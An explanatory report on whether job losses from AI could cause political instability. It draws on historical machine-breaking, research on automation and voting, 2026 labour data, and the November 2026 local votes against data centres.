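The theories suggest that instability depends less on how many people AI harms than on the circumstances in which it harms them. Speed matters because courts, unions and benefit systems take years to adapt. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers, or 9 percent, over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year. The US government counted 7.4 million workers displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year. A labour market that already handles this many could probably absorb the extra losses, though not painlessly. If all 15 million lost their jobs in two years, AI would displace 7.5 million a year, three times the recent rate. Goldman's economists don't predict this, but they warn that companies tend to automate faster in recessions, when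 displaced workers have the most trouble finding other jobs.

Many separate losses become a political cause only when people blame the same thing for them. When a factory closes, a whole town has the same explanation for its losses. Losses caused by AI could be harder to connect, because each company makes its own decision and may have several reasons for it. But people could also blame AI for losses it didn't cause, especially if employers encourage them to.

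Even widespread, well-organised anger can lead to ordinary politics. If elections are fair, courts work and an opposition is willing to take up the cause, the likely result is new legislation. Disagreement among the powerful usually helps keep the conflict within these institutions, because it gives opponents of AI access to lawyers, donors and votes in the legislature. Such disagreement becomes dangerous when one faction encourages violence, or when police and soldiers disagree about whether to restore order. The worst case would be sudden losses that many people blame on the same culprits, in a country where elections and courts no longer seem to change anything and the elite is too divided to respond.

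### When policy swings are the problem

Governments could also create instability by overreacting. Barak's hypothetical scenario in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* starts with large job losses that the public blames on AI, fairly or not. Opposition slows datacentre construction, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. This widens the gap between people who have good AI and people who don't. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models. From then on, the best systems are available only to the companies that build them and to national security agencies.

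Nobody outside knows how powerful those systems are, and rumours spread. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

Barak presents this only as a rough outline of one possibility, and a long chain of events is unlikely to happen exactly as described. A chain of seven steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, would have about an 8 percent chance of happening in full. But the middle of his scenario is plausible without the war at the end. Public anger is most effective against AI that the public can see. Hospitals and carmakers need regulators' approval, and a city council can refuse permission for driverless taxis. Military systems are often secret, and laws on AI tend to exempt them, as the European Union's AI Act does. A government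 under pressure could therefore restrict a cancer-screening tool, believe it had responded, and continue its work on autonomous weapons.

Policy swings do further damage because people plan around the current policy. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system can't immediately replace it after a ban, just as the Pentagon couldn't immediately give up Claude. If the ban is later reversed, the people who campaigned for it feel cheated. Equally strict restrictions would avoid much of this if a legislature debated them in advance and phased them in. Barak also expects better policy from governments that prepare their response to job losses before the public demands one.

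### Would mass unemployment cause unrest?

Wilkins cautiously makes the popular argument that workers depend on their jobs to survive, so mass unemployment would leave millions of people with nothing to lose. This assumes that desperate people rebel, but studies have often found that unemployed people withdraw.

The best-known example of unemployment making people less politically active is Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its only large employer, a textile factory, around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found a "weary community" there, although they had expected that unemployment might radicalise people. The villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had far more free time and borrowing had become free. Many dropped out of clubs and cancelled their political newspapers. In the United States, Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba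 (1979) surveyed unemployed people after the recession of the mid-1970s and found that they were suffering but had not become much more radical or politically active. Losing a job takes away colleagues, routine and often confidence, all of which help people to organise.

However, these studies describe people who had lost their jobs, and people who still have jobs may react differently. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky (2014) found that higher unemployment raised voter turnout in American elections for governor, perhaps because employed people worried about losing their jobs. Unemployment from AI could also last longer than unemployment from a recession and affect more people with degrees, contacts and experience of running things. Marienthal shows that mass unemployment need not cause unrest, but it is weak evidence that unemployment from AI would be peaceful.

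Barak gives another reason for doubt, arguing that if AI has an enormous effect on the economy, it will also produce enormous growth, which could pay for a larger safety net and still reduce the national deficit. Goldman's projections allow a rough check. The bank assumes AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. If American output, now roughly $30 trillion a year, rose by the same proportion, the gain would be about $4.5 trillion a year. Paying all 15 million displaced workers $60,000 a year would cost $0.9 trillion, a fifth of the gain.

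The country could therefore afford it, but legislators would have to tax the winners, some of whom could move their profits abroad. The job losses might also come years before most of the growth. And money would resolve only some grievances, since it can replace a salary but won't restore demand for an illustrator's skills or reassure people who fear catastrophe.

### AI and jobs in 2026

None of this has had a real test yet, because AI has not caused mass unemployment. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But unemployment was only 4 percent, and employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, far more than in 2025. Economists disagree about whether AI is already hurting particular groups.

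The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. An August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

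The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in the most exposed occupations and in the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere, and the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Companies mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was steady or rising where they use it to support their own work.

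Critics have other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the pattern in the original study. The Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch points out that the change began in 2022, when AI could do little more than chat, and finds that most of the gaps disappear outside the technology industry and outside the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they exclude technology companies and allow for interest rates, and that it kept growing after rates peaked. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys.

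Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was entering the job market and many companies had adopted AI. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching did not change the result. This is good evidence against a general crisis for graduates, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford findings, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a teacher is employed even though one fewer young person works in an exposed occupation.

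Studies of the whole labour market have found even less. In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the share of Americans in highly exposed jobs had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, the Budget Lab still saw no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that 11 percent of employers using AI had cut staff in the previous year, compared with 12 percent of those that weren't using it, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* ("AI isn't leading to mass layoffs yet").

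Employers' announcements sound more alarming. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 101,743 planned job cuts in the first half of 2026, more than for any other reason. But a company may cite AI to avoid admitting that it hired too many people. The numbers are also small for the American economy. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that Goldman attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

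For people who do lose such jobs, the effects may be serious. Another Goldman analysis, described in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), found that workers probably displaced by AI since 2025 took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find a new job. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Survey respondents weren't asked why they lost their jobs, so Goldman had to guess whether AI was the cause based on their occupation, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position.

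Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies suggest why these losses have been hard to see. Only two companies had abolished a role and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. Nine had cut back on outside contractors, and one of the nine had dropped well over a hundred, all abroad. The companies are Anthropic's customers and aren't a representative sample. If the pattern is common, though, many of the people who lose out to AI will never know it, and some of the others will live abroad and be unable to vote against the politicians who allowed it.

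## How did earlier waves of automation affect politics?

AI has so far put few people out of work, so most of the evidence on how people respond politically to automation comes from older machines. The best-known opponents of those machines are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. Many Luddites made their living from the kind of machine they broke, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology.

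### What the Luddites wanted

In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, stocking-makers had worked at knitting frames for generations. They objected to how some employers used the frames: cutting piece rates, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and having wide sheets of fabric cut up and sewn into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The Luddites often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to the machines themselves. They wanted employers to give up gig mills and shearing frames, which did the same work with far fewer people. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, though high food prices caused much of the rioting there.

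Most of these workers had no vote, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made trade unions illegal. They could still petition Parliament, and did so for years. The croppers asked it to enforce a Tudor law against gig mills, but Parliament suspended the old laws on the woollen industry and repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. While others were breaking frames, the Nottinghamshire knitters raised money for a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version, which the Lords rejected in July 1812. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because it put pressure on employers when workers could not lawfully organise a strike.

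The government treated the attacks as an insurrection. It sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, as Frey, Berger and Chen point out in *Political machinery* (2018). In March 1812, the Frame-Breaking Act made destroying a knitting frame punishable by death. The heaviest penalty had previously been 14 years' transportation to Australia. Lord Byron, who had an estate in Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords.

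The violence got worse that spring. In April, more than a hundred men attacked a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, where the defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, other Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men for crimes such as murder, robbery and attacking a mill, which carried the death penalty under older laws.

Troops, informers and hangings therefore probably did more to end the campaign than the new Act. Conditions also improved as some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages, the government lifted trade restrictions that had cost the textile industry its American customers, and food became cheaper after the harvest of 1813. Attacks resumed in the slump after the Napoleonic Wars. The last big one was a raid on a Loughborough lace factory in June 1816, after which the authorities hanged several more men.

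The Luddites won wage rises but did not stop the machines from spreading. Frey and colleagues overlook the wage rises when they write that the Luddites achieved nothing except to make the government deploy a larger army. The Luddites were right to be pessimistic about their own prospects. According to estimates that Frey and colleagues cite, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14 percent, and people worked longer hours. Economic historians still argue about the wage figures. Even if the Industrial Revolution eventually made almost everyone richer, a cropper who lost his trade in 1812 probably did not live long enough to benefit much.

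### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties over the next two years, often after a farmer had received a threatening letter signed "Captain Swing". Threshing means beating grain to separate it from the husks. Labourers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it could provide half of their income for the season. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could thresh as much as five could by hand.

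Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. No official record shows where the machines were, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually in notices of farms for sale or to let. They added machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's surveys and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

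This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared a riot decided not to buy one, or overstate it if something else about a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type had no clear connection with unrest in the decades before 1830, but from 1830 to 1832 parishes with lighter soil had many more riots.

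From this, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, although the average parish had only 0.3. The estimate is hard to take literally because the data probably miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in an advertisement for one. If the records caught one machine in nine, the effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat-growing districts may have had other grievances in 1830, such as a worse shortage of winter work, although they had not been unusually restless before.

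The link between machines and riots was much weaker where people could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, it was only about a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth consider these two results only suggestive, because the samples were too small for the soil method, so they relied on simple comparisons.

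The army put down the riots and a special court passed 252 death sentences. The authorities commuted most of them but hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500. But Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the farm labourers were the most successful machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers stopped using threshing machines for years afterwards. The labourers were poorer and less organised than the Luddites, but a farmer with plenty of cheap labour lost less by giving up a machine than a mill owner did.

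### Did the riots bring about reform?

In 1832, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which abolished many seats that had hardly any voters and gave the vote to more middle-class men. Historians disagree about whether unrest caused it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when they fear revolution. A promise of higher wages or poor relief isn't enough, because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. The vote gives people some power to make later governments keep their promises.

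Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some support for this in 2015. They counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that places with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. But they later studied how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the reform bill survived by one vote, and found that rural violence had made no difference. Urban violence, peaceful campaigning and the members' own electoral interests all had some influence.

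Other explanations for the Reform Act have little to do with threshing machines. The governing Tories had split in 1829 over whether Catholics could sit in Parliament, and the opposition Whigs expected to gain from abolishing seats that Tory patrons controlled. France had a revolution in July 1830. When the Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831, people in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby rioted explicitly over the vote. The Swing riots probably frightened some voters into supporting reform, but the Act might well have passed without those riots.

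Concessions made under pressure can benefit a different group from the one that applied the pressure. The rioters gained little from the 1832 Reform Act. Farm labourers still couldn't vote, and two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Workers in today's democracies can vote, so researchers have looked for the effects of automation in election results. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They needed to know how much robots had affected each voter, but a voter's current job is a poor guide. For example, a security guard's job looks safe from robots, but he might have had a better job in a car factory if robots hadn't taken it.

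Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots that year. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where the research took place, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 25th, when average support was about 5 percent. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* gives a smaller effect of 2.8 points, on a baseline of 4.8 percent. Either effect would be large relative to the parties' average support.

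The estimate of exposure depends partly on a person's skills, age and region, which also affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots. The researchers' result holds when they control for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. These controls may cause them to understate the effect of robots, since Stanig says exposure to automation also makes people more hostile to immigrants and more worried about their status.

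Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that the radical left gained from automation too, but much less. Exposed workers were also less satisfied with democracy. Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why workers' discontent benefited the right. He told Dolan that automation is only one of many causes of the radical right's success and that it makes little sense to argue whether the cause is economic or cultural.

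Voters can react this way without losing their jobs. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* reviews several studies that connect the populist vote to fear of losing social status. In one of them, Thomas Kurer found that populist support came mainly from people who still had routine jobs and felt they were falling behind. Those who had lost such jobs were more likely to stop voting, much like the unemployed in Marienthal, who withdrew from politics. Kurer's finding implies that automation can affect politics before it causes job losses.

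Colantone is fairly optimistic about what governments could do. He told Bocconi that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but that the companies that adopt robots tend to be successful, so a government could tax them to help the people and regions that lose out.

### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the 2016 US presidential election. They measured each area's exposure by multiplying the share of its workers in each industry in 2011 by the national growth in that industry's use of robots over the next four years. A county with many car workers therefore counts as highly exposed even if its own factory bought no robots. They then compared Trump's share of the two-party vote with Mitt Romney's in 2012, across 3,108 counties.

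Trump gained more in counties that were more exposed to robots. In the simplest comparison, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points. But exposed counties also tended to be rural and have fewer graduates. The gain fell to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues compared only counties in the same state and controlled for demographics, industry, trade with China and other factors. They preferred an estimate of 1.3 points, which uses the industries each area had in 1980, because these can't reflect more recent local shocks. A second method, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to be informative once they included every control.

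"Political Machinery: Did Robots Swing the 2016 US Presidential Election?" is most quoted for its estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less. With 75 percent less growth, she would also have won Wisconsin. With 95 percent less, she would also have won Pennsylvania and the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260.

This assumes that robots changed votes at the same rate in every county, and that nothing else would have been different without them. But an American factory that bought no robots might have lost orders to a foreign one that did, and its workers might have been just as angry. The campaigns would also have had different voters to persuade.

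The calculation also uses 1.3 points as an exact figure, although the paper's margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2.1. In the scenario where Clinton becomes president, she wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent, or several hundred votes out of six million. If the 0.5-point estimate is right, she gains Michigan but still loses the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes combined, so almost anything that moved a small share of voters could have decided the result. The study is reasonable evidence that robots helped Trump in some places, but much weaker evidence that he would have lost without them.

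### Blaming trade and immigration

Trump hardly mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs and blamed their loss on trade and immigration. The political scientist Nicole Wu has found that workers at risk from automation tend to blame the same things.

Wu classified the jobs of 2,652 people in a 2016 national survey and matched each job with a published estimate of how likely computers were to take it over. People in riskier jobs were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she allowed for education, income, party, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups. They were no more hostile than others to offshoring, but about 70 percent of all respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

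These workers might have had good reasons to oppose trade if imports also threatened their jobs. Wu repeated the test for people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant staff, whose work can't easily move abroad, and found much the same pattern. This makes misplaced blame more plausible but doesn't prove it. A waiter in a town that lost its factory to foreign competition may dislike trade for sensible reasons, and people in jobs at risk may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record.

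Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether workers would blame foreigners less if they knew about the threat to jobs from automation. Participants who learned about this threat were no less opposed to immigration and trade than before, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that they also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for the change.

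Surveys suggest that people know about automation but don't think of it as a political issue. When a 2014 poll gave out-of-work Americans a list of possible reasons for their situation, 35 percent said technology had replaced jobs and 32 percent said jobs had gone overseas. But when the survey Wu used asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Immigrants and foreign factories are easier to campaign against than machines, because a politician can promise a wall or a tariff, and few voters want to give up cash machines to bring back bank clerks.

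### Evidence on AI and political attitudes

There is much less evidence on AI. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, by Anil Menon and Zhang, describes an experiment in which Americans read different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, the earliest being 2026. Those who read that it was coming soon became somewhat more worried about losing jobs, but no more supportive of retraining or a basic income. Zhang had found something similar for automation in general, years before ChatGPT.

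In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked whether AI could provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which 6,000 respondents judged descriptions that differed in several ways at once. This method can separate dislike of AI from dislike of the job losses or price changes that come with it. But people's opinions about a described policy may not predict how they would vote, since AI would compete with other issues for attention in a real campaign.

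*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* tests whether people in 26 European countries are more likely to support the radical right if their occupations are exposed to AI. Its survey data come from about 2016 to 2022, so they mostly describe people whose work AI might later affect and can't show how someone votes after losing a job to a language model.

### What may be different this time

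Whether displaced workers can find other work will probably affect how they react to AI, as it did with earlier machines. Threshing machines caused fewer riots near manufacturing towns. Frey and colleagues point out that American telephone operators and dockworkers lost their jobs to machines in the twentieth century without any comparable revolt, because industry was expanding and most workers could move to better-paid jobs. If AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to, other work would do much less to prevent unrest.

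Robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, while AI can do parts of the work of programmers, lawyers and accountants. Graduates vote more often than other people, and in western Europe they are much less likely to support the radical right. Graduates angry about AI might turn instead to the left, to professional bodies that can restrict who does certain work, or to parties that don't exist yet. So even if the European results on robots correctly predict how much anger AI would cause, they are a poor guide to who would benefit from it.

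AI may also spread faster than industrial robots did. The number of industrial robots in the United States rose only from about 1.3 to 1.7 per thousand workers between 2009 and 2015, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT within three years of its release. Caprettini and Voth think threshing machines provoked so much unrest because they quickly removed the main winter income of most labourers in a region, while later technologies affected fewer people, and more gradually. AI could affect workers just as quickly, but so far its effects are scattered across many towns and occupations.

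AI companies are also easier to blame than robot makers were. Few voters in 2016 could have named a company that made industrial robots, but the leading AI companies are already well known, so politicians no longer have to choose a foreign target. This could reduce misplaced blame, or politicians could blame AI companies as well as immigrants and China.

The Luddites had almost no lawful way to stop a machine, but in a democracy most people whose jobs AI threatens can vote. Frey and colleagues wonder whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Nobody knows how many would still vote for such limits if prices rose as a result.

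## How strong is opposition to AI, and has it caused instability?

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Only 10 percent were more excited that year.

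People can worry about AI and still use it. About a third of American adults told Pew in 2025 that they had used ChatGPT. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. People can support such rules without wanting to stop AI, so these surveys show that the public is wary of the technology but not how many people want to get rid of it.

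### Opinion on data centres

Americans are more united against data centres. In an academic survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats and 52 percent among Republicans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports 75 percent opposition in a survey published the same month by the news site Heatmap. Sampling error with 1,000 people is only about three points, so the two surveys probably differed in their wording or in whom they reached.

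When Pew asked about comfort rather than opposition, six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a majority in a Gallup poll released in May had concerns about data-centre construction near them. The Gallup result is weaker evidence of opposition than the two August surveys, because someone with concerns might still accept a data centre if it came with cheaper electricity.

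All of these questions are about a building near the respondent's home. Many people would also object to a prison or waste incinerator nearby but still agree that the country needs one. When the academics asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI or the industry.

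But people who dislike AI are also more likely to oppose data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in its exit poll thought AI did more harm than good. In the same poll, these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. A resident who distrusts AI may find it easier to complain about noise, because a zoning board is allowed to consider it. Opposition to data centres therefore mixes opposition to AI with ordinary objections to large industrial buildings, and no survey has cleanly separated the two.

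### Countries where AI is popular

In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

The real difference is probably smaller. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) compared direct questions about support for the Chinese regime with a method that hid each person's answer, and found that direct questions inflated support by roughly 25 percentage points. Questions about AI are less sensitive, so the effect should be smaller, but its size is unknown.

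In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Americans and Italians tied for the highest, at 50 percent. Fear of the government can't explain South Korea's result, because the country is a democracy with a competitive press. Advanced AI might therefore arrive in some democracies without much of a backlash, and American evidence is a poor guide to what would happen in South Korea.

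### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Counts of blocked projects vary widely. HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* reports that S&P Global, a financial data company, counted more than 145 American data-centre projects delayed or cancelled by early August 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the country expects to add by 2027.

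Both numbers can be right only if they count different things. The larger number may include proposals that companies withdrew early, or projects that stalled because they couldn't get power or finance. The smaller one may cover only big sites where local bans clearly caused the delay. Counting the effects of opposition requires judging which projects would have gone ahead without it, and that is often a guess.

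Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures are the announced values of whole projects, and most of that money had not been spent. Blocked projects can also be revived. In August 2025, for example, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex a large data-centre site, but the developer continued the project outside the city limits.

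Counts of moratoriums have a similar problem. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, and that officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. A list of moratoriums would have included Texas from the day of the announcement, while the state was still issuing permits. Even an enforced local ban may not affect a project that already has permission, because many states protect developers' existing rights.

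### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41. These figures come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| What the measure proposed | Measures | Result |
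|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large facilities only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Permission for particular sites or negotiations | 6 | Rejected |
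| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only five of the 41 measures were complete bans, despite The New Republic's headline that ten states "all voted to ban them". Nine of the 40 results were advisory. Perry, an Ohio village, only required developers who want tax breaks to give financial guarantees that they will deliver what they promise.

A second tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes any measure whose question is directly about data centres and classifies each result as restricting or allowing them. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that it listed 45 measures, and FOX 2 Detroit reports its final count as 44 for restriction. The two trackers include different measures, but each records only one defeat for opponents of data centres.

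That defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against extra review of large developments. The measure would have applied to factories as well as data centres, but not to the data centre that Harwood had already approved. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres.

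The 41 places are also far from a random sample. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, and most have never voted on data centres. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer wants to build nearby and residents are angry enough to collect signatures. Opponents usually win once they force a vote, but these results can't show that they would win everywhere, although the national surveys suggest that they often would.

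A vote in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December was a clearer exception. About 65 percent of the roughly 1,006 people who voted approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that the developer Serverfarm had already started building, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The company, not local taxpayers, has to repay the bonds, and the town expects more than 200 permanent jobs. Serverfarm had also given $150,000 to local schools. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the company's spending had won people over. She said nothing more could be done to stop the project and that she would now try to get more residents involved in local politics.

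McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, found that supporters of limits on data centers had won 46 of the 47 votes up to 13 November. With Clarksville's two measures included, they have won 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote for 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled one for 15 December.

The next large test is in Coweta County, south-west of Atlanta, where commissioners voted 3–2 in April to rezone land for Project Sail, a $17 billion data-centre campus. On 12 January 2027, residents will vote on whether to cancel the rezoning and ban data centres throughout the county. Organisers needed 10,971 valid signatures and got 11,065, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* (2026). One organiser, Kristin Wade, works in technology and thinks the country needs data centres. She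 objects to putting them on land the county had set aside for conservation, and would rather avoid a complete ban.

### Did data centres decide the elections?

Two Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data centres, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, won governorships that Republicans had held for decades, according to Reuters reporting in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Hinojosa defeated Abbott. In Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton won the governorship. Sherrod Brown won 50 percent to 45.1 there against Senator Jon Husted, whom Brown's advertisements had called "the face of data centers".

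The most quoted evidence that the issue mattered is an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

An exit poll of this kind can't show that an issue decided a race. Voters can call several issues crucial, so 56 percent for one of them doesn't mean 56 percent voted because of it. HeadTopics reports that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the poll, behind issues including government corruption, the war in Iran and the cost of living. The answers also don't show how the issue affected anyone's choice. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres may call them crucial but vote as she would have anyway.

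Some of Brown's supporters may have backed Brown first and come to care about data centres later, because Brown kept talking about them. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that people often adopt the policies of politicians they already support.

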